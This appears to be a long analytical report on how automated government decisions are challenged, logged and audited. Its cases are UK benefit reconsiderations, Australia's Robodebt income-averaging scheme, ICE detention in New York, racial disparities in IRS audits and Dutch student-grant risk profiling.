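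DWP's *PIP Mandatory Reconsiderations* (2026) helps explain why some people don't challenge decisions. Researchers interviewed 37 claimants, 20 of whom had not asked for a reconsideration. Some of the 20 were satisfied with their award, but others were emotionally exhausted or thought a challenge would change nothing. Some could not recall the letter explaining how to dispute the decision, and none of these people disputed it. But one person who had scored no points knew what to do and by when, and still did not challenge. A clear notice can remove one obstacle and leave others. Participants asked for an online option and for DWP to include the challenge form with the decision letter. The researchers did not follow up to find out whose challenges succeeded.

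The high success rate at hearings does not show that the unchallenged decisions were right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 refused claimants appeal and 65 win. If everyone with a good case appealed, the other 900 refusals were all correct. But if the illness that entitled people to the benefit also prevented them from appealing, hundreds of the 900 could be wrong.

The success rate of appeals also doesn't show that the unchallenged decisions were as bad as the challenged ones. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, and advisers may discourage weak ones. And a claimant can win with evidence the original official never saw.

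Someone has to check unchallenged decisions to find out whether they were right. Michigan's unemployment agency did this with its fraud findings and reversed about 70% of them. PIP may be very different, but the Michigan review shows that the lack of a challenge can be weak evidence that a decision was right.

### What reviewers can do with technical records

A tribunal can check many decisions without technical expertise, for example by comparing a wage figure with a payslip or a stated reason with the relevant regulation. It is more likely to need expert help if the dispute is about whether the software applied a rule correctly or whether a model treats one group worse than another.

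Alshehri (2025) analysed 53 documents, including judgments, government reports and expert evidence, for a University of York doctoral thesis, *Challenges in Reviewing Automated Decision-Making in UK Administrative Justice*. Alshehri grouped the obstacles that reviewers face into a lack of transparency, gaps in regulation and a lack of expertise. The thesis is useful for identifying these problems but can't show how common they are, because Alshehri selected documents that mentioned them. It includes no interviews with judges and draws on criminal and consumer law because there are few published cases about automated administrative decisions.

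Some of the evidence on reviewers' expertise is indirect. Alshehri uses a case about statistics held by England's exams regulator to argue that a tribunal's limited technical knowledge affects its ability to assess such data. A 2024 survey of judges found problems with IT support and training, but it was not about automated government decisions.

Access to records may be as big a problem. The Post Office disclosed many crucial error logs and incident records very late in the litigation over Horizon, its accounting software. With help from technical experts, the court then found that faults in Horizon could produce false shortfalls in branch accounts. In a case about police facial recognition, an expert had no access to the datasets and so could not say whether the system discriminated.

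Most people disputing a single benefit payment cannot afford expert help. Claimants normally have only three months to apply for judicial review, which leaves little time to obtain a log and have someone analyse it. Alshehri reports that Cobbe, one of the researchers behind the reviewability framework, has suggested extending the limit to between six and twelve months for automated decisions.

Ombudsmen could in principle investigate how an agency's system works without charging the person who complained. Alshehri found no case of an ombudsman investigating an automated decision. According to one of the documents, the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, which handles complaints about British government departments, cannot start an investigation on its own initiative. People who don't know that software affected their case are unlikely to complain about it.

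Caseworkers handle many disputes that never reach a tribunal or an ombudsman. If their records include an explanation from the AI system, it may persuade them whether or not the system is right. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants answered a question, saw an AI suggestion with an explanation, and could then change their answer. When participants without AI experience saw a written explanation, they switched to the AI's answer 76.7% of the time if it was right and 73.3% if it was wrong. Those with AI experience distinguished better between right and wrong answers, switching 51.1% and 36.9% of the time, respectively. The participants were not caseworkers reviewing real claims, but the result is a good reason to give caseworkers the original documents along with the system's explanation.

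### The claimant's record and the engineer's record

A claimant and an engineer need different information about the same decision. Suppose a woman earned £1,200 in June, but the benefits agency received her employer's report twice and its system counted £2,400. If the benefit falls by 55p for each extra pound of earnings, she loses £660.

| Question | What the claimant needs | What the engineer needs |
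|---|---|---|
| What did the agency decide? | "We reduced your June payment by £660 because your earnings went up" | Case number, calculated amount and time |
| On which facts? | "Two payments of £1,200 from your employer, both dated 28 June" | Both incoming messages and the result of any check for duplicates |
| Under which rule? | The 55p rule in plain words, with the regulation | The version of the code that ran |
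| What would change the result? | "A payslip or bank statement showing only one payment" | A test that reproduces the fault |
| By when? | The deadline for objecting and how to do it | The date on which the system deletes the log |

The claimant can see the mistake at once in her version and knows what to send. The same mistake appears in the engineer's version, but she would have to notice two nearly identical messages among many entries, and she still would not know her deadline.

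Both versions should carry the same reference number. If the agency insisted that there really were two payments, her adviser could use the number to ask for the original messages and show that they were copies of one report. Her challenge would normally correct only her own payment, but an engineer could use the messages to search for other people with the same duplicate. Lyons and colleagues point out that reviewing individual decisions may not reveal a fault built into an algorithm, and that an audit may be better suited to finding it.

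## Robodebt and the tribunal rulings that did not stop it

Robodebt shows that a faulty rule can stay in use despite hundreds of successful challenges. From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government calculated welfare debts from tax data using a method the law did not allow. A tribunal repeatedly rejected the method, but officials corrected the debts in those cases and kept raising others the same way. They gave up the method only after two people went to the Federal Court. The government then refunded about 381,000 people, very few of whom had been to the tribunal.

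The most detailed account comes from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that heard 115 witnesses and obtained more than 958,000 government documents. The commission's overview appears in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The Department of Human Services paid benefits and collected debts, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for policy and legislation.

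### How averaging created debts

Australian unemployment and student benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but employers reported earnings to the tax office for longer periods, often a whole financial year. Robodebt divided the employer's total evenly across the fortnights in that period and compared the result with what the person had declared.

Suppose a woman spends 13 fortnights on benefit, correctly declaring no income, then finds a job and earns A$26,000 in the remaining 13 fortnights of the year.

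| | Each of 13 fortnights on benefit | Each of 13 fortnights in work |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | A$0 | A$2,000 |
| Averaged income | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |

The averaged figures make it look as if she failed to report A$1,000 of income in every fortnight she received the benefit. If that income would have reduced her benefit by A$400 a fortnight (an invented figure), the system calculates a debt of 13 × A$400, or A$5,200, even though she owes nothing. Human Services also added a 10% penalty, which brings the total to A$5,720.

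The Social Security Act 1991 bases benefits on actual fortnightly income, so a debt calculated this way has no legal basis, even if a log records the calculation accurately.

Averaging works for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. Before Robodebt, officials used it occasionally, usually with the person's agreement and other evidence of regular pay, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). But Terry Carney (2026), in *Australian Social Services Scandals*, reports that the department's own data showed stable incomes for fewer than one in ten recipients. Carney, an emeritus law professor, ruled on Robodebt cases as a tribunal member, so he took part in the events he analyses.

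For years before Robodebt, officials matched tax and benefit records and treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate. Each year they reviewed the roughly 20,000 most suspicious files, contacted the recipients and, where necessary, asked employers for details. From September 2016, Robodebt sent 20,000 notices a week, and recipients had to disprove the averaged income figure themselves.

### Legal advice and the Cabinet proposal

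Human Services developed the idea in 2014. Its own analysis that year found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts staff had calculated manually. The percentage doesn't show how large the differences were, but it was a clear warning. Officials from the two departments discussed the plan that October in informal meetings and kept no minutes.

Lawyers at Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. In February 2015, officials told ministers in a written briefing that the plan would need a change in the law. The Social Services minister, Scott Morrison, signed the briefing on 20 February. By 3 March, Human Services had drafted a Cabinet proposal stating that no legislation was needed. The final version did not mention averaging and claimed that officials would assess income the same way as before.

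This was only the first of several pieces of legal advice:

| Date | Adviser | Advice on averaging | What officials did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Social Services' lawyers | Possibly inconsistent with the law | Left averaging out of the Cabinet proposal |
| 2017 | A Social Services lawyer | Allowed "as a last resort" | Used the advice to defend the scheme |
| August 2018 | Clayton Utz, a law firm | Not permissible | Never had the draft finalised |
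| March 2019 | Australian Government Solicitor | No legal basis in the case at hand | Cancelled that debt and sought more advice |
| September 2019 | Solicitor-General | Cannot prove a debt without further evidence | Settled a court case |

The 2017 advice cited no legislation or case law. Human Services interpreted "last resort" loosely, using averaging when staff could have asked the person's employer. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's internal reviews, told the Royal Commission that staff used averaging after two failed attempts to contact someone, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

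The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated the scheme in early 2017. Social Services initially provided the favourable 2017 advice but not the 2014 advice. When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier documents, officials handed over the 2014 advice but falsely claimed that Human Services had since changed the process to deal with the problem. The Ombudsman's report in April found technical faults but concluded that the business rules the software followed accurately reflected the law. The Ombudsman did not publicly question whether those rules had any legal authority. Ministers cited the report against their critics for years.

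### What the letters left out

The first letter asked people to go online and confirm or correct the income their employer had reported. Many confirmed it because it was what they had earned that year. Nobody had warned them that the system would then average it over the whole period, including fortnights when they had not worked.

Human Services left the compliance team's phone number out of these letters to make people respond online. It sent them to old postal addresses and to online accounts that former recipients no longer checked. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact. If someone did not respond, the system averaged their income and raised a debt. By 27 January 2017, it had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online process.

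The debt notices did not explain the calculation. To challenge it, people needed payslips from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months.

A useful notice would have listed each fortnight separately. The woman in the example would have seen an entry such as "1–14 March: you declared A$0, we used A$1,000" and known at once what was wrong. The system had both numbers, because it compared them to calculate the debt. In July 2023, Community Legal Centres Australia warned in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* that debt letters still gave little information about how a debt had arisen.

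### The tribunal rulings

People who disputed a debt could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal (AAT) after an internal review. Its first tier heard social security cases in private and free of charge, usually without anyone from the department present. Members reconsidered the whole decision and could replace it.

Bill Shorten, the minister for government services, told Parliament that the Royal Commission had counted 424 cases in which the AAT found it wrong to use averaging for all or part of a debt (Department of Social Services, *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*). *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, by the federal judge Emilios Kyrou (2024), cites the commission's report for a slightly higher count of 431 decisions between 2016 and 2022. It adds that about 114 other decisions accepted averaging in the circumstances of the case,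 so on these figures the department lost about 79% of the time.

Most tribunal members could set a debt aside without deciding whether the whole scheme was unlawful, because an average did not prove what the person had earned. *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026) counts about 210 decisions that went further and held the method unlawful.

Carney made the first of five such rulings himself on 8 March 2017. He had ordered the department to answer specific legal questions and invited it to the hearing. The department did not attend. Its written submissions left two questions unanswered and did not address whether averaging was lawful. He held that averaged tax data could not prove an overpayment or create a debt in law.

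His ruling bound nobody else, because an AAT member decides only the case at hand. Other members could reach the opposite conclusion, and some did. Social security law required the secretary of Social Services to have "due regard" to relevant AAT decisions, which is weaker than a duty to follow them. But the Royal Commission found that nobody had told the secretary about the adverse rulings.

The AAT did not publish first-tier decisions, partly to protect privacy, so someone with an identical debt could not look up Carney's reasoning and use it. A member hearing a similar case might not know about it either, unless the department mentioned it. The department did not tell the AAT about the ruling in later cases, although its duty to act fairly as a government litigant required it to.

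The department could have appealed to the AAT's second tier, which usually published its decisions. Its lawyers concluded that Carney had made no legal error. In May 2018, an official recommended against appealing another decision because an appeal would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and might undermine the whole scheme. This is strong evidence that officials understood what the rulings meant.

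Human Services complied with the AAT's ruling in each case, usually by recalculating the debt from other evidence, but kept averaging everyone else's income. It argued that AAT members disagreed with one another. They did, and the department could not follow conflicting decisions, but an appeal was the obvious way to settle the question. If its lawyers thought the adverse rulings were correct, the department should have followed them in other cases too.

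Bundy told the Royal Commission that she had never read Carney's ruling. She said the AAT made 13,000 decisions a year and her branch of 400 people could not read them all. That workload reasonably explains why she had not read the ruling herself, but the department only needed a way to pick out the decisions that questioned its methods.

Carney's argument eventually reached Social Services through an academic journal. He set it out publicly in 2018, including in *Robo-Debt Illegality* (Carney, 2018). That year, another AAT member relied on one of his articles to hold averaging unlawful. The article and the ruling together prompted the department to consult Clayton Utz. The law firm's draft advice arrived in August 2018, but Robodebt continued for another 15 months.

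### One debt in 2,000

Carney estimates that 0.05% of the unlawful debts, or one in 2,000, reached the AAT. Robodebt raised 794,000 such debts against 526,000 people, so the estimate implies about 400 cases. Counting both the 431 decisions that questioned averaging and the 114 that accepted it gives 545, or 0.07% of the debts.

In Michigan, by comparison, about 7% of the fraud findings went through an appeal. The rates are hard to compare directly because the rules differ, but the Australian process clearly discouraged appeals. People had to complete two internal reviews before they could go to the AAT, and Carney reports that the department delayed or refused to make the formal decision they needed to do so.

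Robodebt cases were hard to count because the department had not tagged them. To find them for the Royal Commission, staff had to search debt files by hand for suspicious runs of identical fortnightly earnings. This took so much work that they could not repeat it for internal reviews, so nobody knows how many people lost at that stage and gave up.

### *Masterton* and *Amato*

A Federal Court judgment would have been public and much harder to ignore. In *Masterton*, filed in February 2019, a woman challenged a debt based on averaging. The government's lawyers advised in March that the method could not establish her debt, because her income had varied. Human Services recalculated the debt from other evidence instead of defending averaging in court. The result was zero, so it cancelled the debt in May, which left the court with nothing to decide.

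The department also cancelled the debt in the second case, *Amato*. But the case continued because the department would not pay interest on the money it had already collected, according to *Unraveling Robodebt* (2023), a University of Sydney interview with Carney. In September 2019, the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, concluded that averaged tax data could not prove a debt without evidence of steady income. The government then settled. In November, the Federal Court declared that averaged income data could not establish that Amato's debt existed.

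On 19 November, shortly before the settlement became final, the government announced that it would stop raising debts solely from averaged data. On the same day, recipients started a class action seeking refunds and compensation. In May 2020, the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose on one of their main claims, unjust enrichment, meaning that it had kept money it had no right to. The government announced refunds soon afterwards and settled the class action in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to start.

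### Refunds from the debt records

The government promised to repay everything it had collected on debts based wholly or partly on averaging and to cancel any unpaid balance. It returned A$746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of nearly A$2,000 each.

The debt records made the refunds possible. Services Australia, which had replaced Human Services, had to identify the debts that relied on averaging and work out what each person had paid. Recipients did not have to produce old payslips, and someone who had never complained could get the same refund as someone who had won at the AAT. The department could have used the records to identify these people in 2017, but it had no reason to search them until it accepted that the debts were unlawful.

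According to the Royal Commission's overview, the government wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. Carney treats this figure as covering both refunds and write-offs. If he is right, about A$1 billion of the debts had never been paid.

The refunds had several gaps. Individual cases were not tagged, so the completeness of the refunds depended on how well the agency could recognise an averaged debt from its files. In its early months, the online system sometimes deleted income people had declared, or counted the same earnings twice because an employer's name did not match. The refunds also did not help people who had spent weeks finding payslips and whose final debts did not rely on averaging.

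The refunds also did not establish what each person should have received. Some people had been overpaid, but the government could not lawfully prove it with averaged income, so it refunded them too. Working out the correct amounts would have required the detailed checks that Robodebt was designed to avoid.

### The second settlement

The Royal Commission's evidence led to more compensation. The blog post *Robodebt State of Play in Sept 2024* (North Coast Voices, 2024) reproduces an announcement by Gordon Legal, the class action's lawyers. They appealed against the first settlement because the commission had uncovered evidence that some senior officials knew the scheme was unlawful. That evidence supported a claim of misfeasance in public office, the deliberate misuse of official power.

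The government agreed to a second settlement in 2025, and the Federal Court approved it on 23 June 2026. About 125,000 people will share A$475 million, an average of A$3,800 each. In September 2026, the government announced a bill to exempt the money from income tax and from the income tests for benefits, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. Without an exemption, the compensation could reduce recipients' welfare payments. The payments are due by the end of 2026, more than six years after the refunds began.

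### Findings about officials and ministers

In a sealed chapter of its report, the Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which investigates federal officials. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, according to its 2026 *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*. It found that Mark Withnell, a Human Services official, intentionally misled Social Services staff in 2015 while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017.

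The commission cleared the other four and did not refer anyone to prosecutors. It found too little admissible evidence to prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt, partly because prosecutors could not use key admissions witnesses made during the investigation. It made no recommendations because the government had already changed the relevant procedures.

Morrison, who later became prime minister, was among those cleared. SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that the NACC blamed shortcomings in the departments for his failure to realise that their advice was misleading. Morrison (2026) says in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* that the NACC's report also clears him of the Royal Commission's allegation that he misled Cabinet.

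The finding that Morrison was not corrupt does not settle whether he asked enough questions. He had signed a briefing that mentioned the need for legislation, and 11 days later the draft Cabinet proposal stated that none was necessary. In his defence, the briefing did not make it obvious that the legislation was needed because of averaging.

### Changes at the tribunal

The Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the Administrative Appeals Tribunal (AAT) in October 2024. It must publish decisions that involve significant legal conclusions or have major implications for government policy, and it can order an agency to attend a hearing. Its president must report recurring faults to ministers and can send an important case to a senior panel, whose decisions other members must consider. Kyrou, who became its president, argued in 2024 that the new tribunal, had it existed, would probably have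 acted on income averaging by March 2017.

The early evidence is mixed. In 2024, a senior AAT panel found that Centrelink had allocated some people's earnings to the wrong fortnights, and the department suspended recovery of the affected debts fairly quickly. The new tribunal's president then referred the problem to the Administrative Review Council, a revived watchdog for administrative law, which declined to hold an inquiry. Carney also points out that the tribunal did not detect unlawful automated penalties for jobseekers. The tribunal can only report patterns that appear in its cases, and most people never appeal.

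The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) also recommended better records of how officials make policy. It said departments should flag important tribunal decisions for senior staff and explain in writing why they have left any legal advice in draft, and the Ombudsman should log its contacts with an agency under investigation. The government accepted all 56 formal recommendations, at least in principle (Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, *Government Response*, 2023), but refused the commissioner's further suggestion to end the automatic exemption of Cabinet documents from freedom of information law. New privacy rules due on 10 December 2026 may require agencies to disclose that they use automated decisions, but the details of a scheme like Robodebt could remain secret.

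### Would better logs have stopped Robodebt?

There is a good argument that logs would have helped. If the department had tagged every averaged debt and linked it to the result of any appeal, a simple report could have shown that it was losing about four cases in five. That would have been much harder for the secretary to miss than hundreds of separate rulings. If each recipient had also received the fortnightly figures, more people would probably have noticed the error and appealed. Two court cases were enough to end the scheme, so even a small increase in challenges could have ended it sooner.

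Clearer reporting may not have helped, because officials already had the 2014 legal advice, their own analysis of averaged debts and hundreds of adverse rulings. The official who warned against an appeal in May 2018 was worried about publicity, which suggests that the department would have kept a clearer report quiet too. A log of the calculation would have shown the software working as designed.

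The second argument is more convincing for logs that stay inside the department. Better internal records would have made ignorance a weaker excuse, but they probably would not have made officials stop. Publishing AAT rulings and including fortnightly figures in the letters would have been more useful, because recipients and their lawyers had a reason to act on that information. Even this might not have been enough without a court case, because newspapers had widely reported wrong debts since December 2016 and the government had responded by attacking its critics.

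An earlier court case could have spared many people. The government's figures list about 1.15 million Robodebt reviews, and 81% of them were in programs that started in early 2017, around the time of Carney's first ruling, or later.

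## Using records in bulk to find patterns

A Robodebt recipient with old payslips could tell from their own case that the debt was miscalculated. Other faults appear only when someone compares many cases. Suppose inspectors visit 60 of every 1,000 students from immigrant families but only 10 of every 1,000 other students. Each visited student's file may contain a plausible reason for the visit, such as an address close to the parents' home, but it will not show that inspectors skipped other students who lived just as close.

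To find a pattern in whom an agency selects, an analyst needs records of the people it left alone as well as those it selected, and a characteristic to compare them by. A gap between two groups does not prove a fault, because the groups may differ in ways that justify it. Analysts have faced these problems in cases about immigration detention in New York, American tax audits and Dutch student grants.

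### Immigration detention in New York

After US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests someone, federal law requires ICE officers to decide case by case whether to detain or release them. Since 2013, ICE has used a computer program called the Risk Classification Assessment to inform this decision. Its inputs include family ties and community connections.

The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) requested data on these decisions under the Freedom of Information Act, but ICE refused and the group had to sue to get it, according to NYCLU's *Jose L. Velesaca v. Decker et al*. A simple comparison over time showed that from 2013 to June 2017, ICE's New York office released about 47% of the people whom the government had classified as low risk. From then until September 2019, it released 3%. These figures come from the complaint in the lawsuit that followed, as reported in Documented's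 *Settlement Forces ICE to Justify Detaining Immigrants with Disabilities* (2022).

A change in the kind of people ICE arrested cannot easily explain the drop, because both percentages cover only people the government considered low risk. According to ACLU's *ICE Defied Court Orders, Maintained Secret No-Release Policy*, the plaintiffs attributed the drop to a mid-2017 change ICE made to the program so that it could no longer recommend release. They also said the program now rated long-standing residents as high risk. If so, the people it still rated as low risk should have been especially strong candidates for release.

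One person's log would have been misleading here, because an entry without a release recommendation looks like an assessment of that person. A reader would need a long run of such entries to see that release is no longer a possible output.

NYCLU and The Bronx Defenders, a public defender organisation, filed the class action *Velesaca v. Decker* in 2020. About a month later, a federal judge ordered ICE's New York office to end its practice of detaining nearly everyone and to assess each person individually. ACLU's *NYCLU and Bronx Defenders Statement on Preliminary Injunction in No-Release Lawsuit* says new detainees were to get a decision within 48 hours of arrest. The plaintiffs soon returned to court, alleging that ICE was still using the altered program. A 2022 settlement gave everyone the office arrests the right to a fair release assessment, according to The Bronx Defenders' *Settlement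 Secures Right to Consideration of Release for People Arrested by ICE*. ICE maintained that it had never had a "No-Release Policy".

### Tax audits and race

The NYCLU could compare one period with another, but testing for racial bias is harder because agencies often hold no data on race. Privacy law may restrict its collection, or an agency may leave it out to keep decisions neutral. Without this data, the agency cannot openly use race in its decisions, but nobody can check whether its rules disadvantage a racial group.

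The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax authority, does not record taxpayers' race, but a 2019 analysis found signs of a racial disparity in its audits. The analysis estimated that the ten most heavily audited counties were predominantly Black, although county averages cannot show which residents the IRS audited.

Better data became available after an executive order on equity. To apply the order to tax audits, Treasury Department economists gave Stanford researchers access to anonymised records, according to Stanford HAI (2023). The records covered about 148 million tax returns and 780,000 audits for the 2014 tax year. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) report the results in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*.

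The researchers estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from their first name, surname and neighbourhood. The calculation starts with the odds for the whole population and multiplies them by how much more common each clue is among Black people than among others. If 12% of people are Black, the starting odds are 0.12/0.88, or about 0.136. If a taxpayer's first name is three times as common among Black people as among others, the surname twice as common and the neighbourhood four times as common, the odds become 0.136 × 3 × 2 × 4, or about 3.3, which is a probability of about 77%.

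This method assumes that the three clues are independent of one another within each racial group. The assumption is probably false, but the results barely changed when the researchers used neighbourhood alone.

They then estimated the audit gap in two ways. The first method counts the taxpayer in the example as 77% Black and 23% non-Black. This mixes the two groups, which tends to understate the gap. It gave audit rates of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for others, a ratio of 2.9. The second method fits a straight line to audit rates as the probability of being Black increases, then compares the two ends of the line. It gave a ratio of 4.7, but it overstates the gap if names and neighbourhoods are also linked to something else that makes audits more likely, such as low income.

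The researchers matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records, which included self-reported race, to check that the true gap in audit rates lay between their two estimates. One estimate erred low and the other high, as expected, so the IRS had audited Black taxpayers at an estimated 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else.

### Where the tax gap came from

In the researchers' main breakdown, most of the gap came from differences in audit rates among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, which supports low- and middle-income workers. Black claimants were 2.9 to 4.4 times as likely to be audited as other claimants. About a fifth of the gap arose because the IRS audits claimants far more often than other taxpayers, and Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the credit.

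The IRS selects most of these audits automatically, without using race. To find out what caused the difference, Elzayn and colleagues simulated other selection rules on returns that the IRS had audited at random, because ordinary audits reveal errors only among people the IRS already suspected. Each simulated rule selected the same share of EITC claimants as the IRS had.

| How the IRS selects claimants | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
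|---|---|---|
| Actual selection for 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Simulation: largest predicted overclaims of tax credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Simulation: largest predicted underpayment of any kind | 0.45% | 1.71% |

Changing the target reverses the racial gap. Credits often depend on children, and Black claimants more often made mistakes about which children they could claim. One likely reason is that the rules bar people from claiming an unmarried partner's child, even if they help support the child. The largest underpayments came from people who hid so much business income that they appeared to qualify for the credit, and these people were disproportionately not Black.

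The IRS keeps its exact selection rules secret, so the simulation is only indirect evidence of how they worked. The evidence is still strong, because official documents describe the main EITC audit programme as a search for ineligible credit claims, and simulating such a search nearly reproduced the actual audit rates.

The IRS also had a practical reason for its choice. Auditing an EITC return with substantial business income costs about $370, compared with $23 for other EITC returns. If the IRS switched to auditing returns with substantial business income, it would find more unpaid tax but might have to carry out fewer audits.

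An individual appeal could not have exposed any of this, because the disparity lay in whom the IRS chose to check. A taxpayer who had wrongly claimed a child might receive an accurate letter and lose a fair appeal.

In September 2023, the IRS told the Senate Finance Committee that its own work had confirmed the general findings and that it had begun changing how it selected EITC cases (IRS, 2023). It also promised to substantially reduce audits by mail of certain refundable credits in the 2024 fiscal year, according to Accounting Today's *IRS to reduce audits of EITC claimants*. By spring 2024, IRS Commissioner Daniel Werfel said the agency had acted to "dramatically reduce" these audits, according to KSL's *IRS acts to address wide disparity in audit rates between Black taxpayers*.

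It is unclear whether the change has lasted. The study's estimates end with the 2018 tax year, and fewer audits alone would not show that it has. If the IRS halved its audits of all EITC claimants, the gap in percentage points would shrink, but Black claimants could still be three times as likely to be audited. To find out, someone with access to newer returns would have to repeat the race estimate. Werfel promised that the agency would publish findings from its continuing research.

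### Dutch student grants

The Dutch student finance agency, DUO, pays a larger grant to students who live away from their parents. From 2012 to 2023, an algorithm gave each recipient a risk score, which was higher for students who were younger, in vocational education or living close to their parents. Staff chose whom to investigate from the resulting list, and a contractor visited those students' homes. If DUO concluded that a student did not live at the stated address, it reclaimed the grant and could add a fine.

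Individual challenges did not expose the bias. Ad Valvas' *Minister should take next step against DUO discrimination*, an opinion piece in a university magazine, says that one in four students successfully contested the accusations and that this raised no alarm at DUO. The education minister confirmed in answers to parliament that most decisions were upheld on objection or appeal (Tweede Kamer, 2023), but neither figure shows whom DUO had chosen to check.

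Journalists found the pattern by asking lawyers about their clients. Of 376 students the lawyers had helped in these disputes, 367 had a migration background, according to the first audit report by Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit that tests algorithms. This was weak evidence about the checks, because students who hire lawyers may differ from other students. But the minister was alarmed enough to stop the selection process in June 2023 and switch to random checks.

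The consultancy PwC then investigated using neighbourhood statistics and found it plausible that DUO had checked people in areas with many migrants more often than their risk scores justified. In March 2024, the government apologised for indirect discrimination, where a seemingly neutral rule disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification.

In May, the national statistics office, Statistics Netherlands, produced firmer numbers by linking DUO's records to data on where students and their parents were born. It gave DUO and the auditors only group totals, rounded to the nearest ten, and withheld results for groups of fewer than ten people. This largely solved the problem of missing group data without giving DUO a list of students' origins.

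Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) used these totals to follow the students who had received the grant in February 2014. Compared with students of Dutch origin, those with a non-European migration background were:

- 2.0 times as likely to get a high risk score
- 6.2 times as likely to be on the list that staff selected for a home visit
- 3.0 times as likely to receive a visit that found no misuse

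An audit of the algorithm alone would have found only the twofold difference. Staff widened that difference when they chose whom to visit, even among students with similar risk scores. The auditors found no sign of deliberate bias by individual officials. They suggested that work instructions could have contributed, for example by excluding student houses from visits.

An audit of the objections procedure would also have missed the bias in whom DUO accused. Students with a non-European background lodged about four in five objections, but DUO upheld objections at the same rate whatever the student's origin.

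The auditors could not tell whether students with a migration background misused the grant more often, because the random samples were too small. However, random checks from 2014 and 2017 showed that age and type of education were poor predictors of misuse. Distance from the parents had some predictive value, but only at certain distances and only for students in higher education. DUO therefore had little basis for claiming that its criteria justified the unequal effect.

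### Auditing without data on origin

Many agencies will not have a statistics office to link their records. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether software could have found the bias in DUO's scores without data on origin. The software repeatedly splits people into clusters with similar characteristics and looks for those with unusual results.

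The researchers divided the 2014 students into three clusters. The algorithm had rated 50% of students in one cluster as high risk, compared with 19% and 3% in the others. Using the Statistics Netherlands totals, the researchers estimated that about 41% of students in the high-risk cluster had a non-European background, compared with 17% and 10% in the other two.

This result is unsurprising, because the software used the same three characteristics that determined the risk score and so was likely to rediscover the scoring rule. The clusters also do not show which protected group, if any, is at a disadvantage. Holstege and colleagues sensibly describe the tool as a starting point for experts, not as proof of discrimination. An agency could use it to decide when to ask for linked data.

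### Repaying students without individual claims

In November 2024, the next education minister, Eppo Bruins, decided to reverse every fine and repayment demand resulting from the risk-based checks between 2012 and June 2023. The decision covered about 10,000 students. Ministerie van OCW's *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2024), the education ministry's letter to parliament of 11 November, explains the reasoning.

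The decisions rested on evidence from home visits and enquiries with neighbours. Bruins expected courts to exclude this evidence because DUO had chosen whom to investigate through a discriminatory process. A court in Overijssel had already excluded such evidence in one case and annulled the decision. DUO had no other evidence and could no longer find out where students had lived years earlier. The same flaw affected every decision, so no student had to prove that they had a migration background, had been discriminated against or were innocent.

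At that point, about 80 court cases were pending and 23 students had asked DUO to reopen a closed case. Together they made up about 1% of the people affected. More might have come forward later, but Bruins did not want to make students go to court, and he expected automatic repayment to be cheaper to administer. He accepted that some students who had deliberately abused the grant would get their money back. The ministry set aside about €47 million for the repayments and €14 million for administration.

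DUO began repaying students in September 2025 and expects to finish in 2028. Ministerie van OCW's *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2026), a letter of 2 April, adds a plan for damages. DUO is to offer €2,000 plus interest to each student it penalised, and €500 to each of about 12,000 students it visited but did not penalise. Penalised students can ask for an individual assessment instead, but they must then prove their losses and give up the standard offer.

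DUO can make automatic offers only to students it knows it checked. DUO also tested the risk-based checks in pilots between 2009 and 2012, with visits to up to 4,000 students. The ministry accepts that these students have the same legal right to have a decision reversed if they ask, but DUO has no accurate list of them, so they have to come forward themselves.

### What made the analyses work

In all three cases, the agency held structured records that an analyst could count. The records linked each outcome to what the agency had known beforehand, for example a detention to an earlier low risk rating. People outside the agency got access to the records, and someone had the power to act on the results.

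| Case | How outsiders got the data | What they compared | Who acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York detention | A freedom of information lawsuit | Release rates before and after June 2017 | A federal court |
| American tax audits | Cooperation with the Treasury | Audit rates by estimated race | The IRS |
| Dutch student grants | An audit for DUO with linked statistics | Checks by migration background | The education minister |

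The conditions also help explain why records sometimes go unused. The 2019 county estimates did not link individual taxpayers to audits. Australia did not search its Robodebt records for people to refund until it had accepted that the debts were unlawful. The designers of the Dutch compensation scheme overlooked the letter register.

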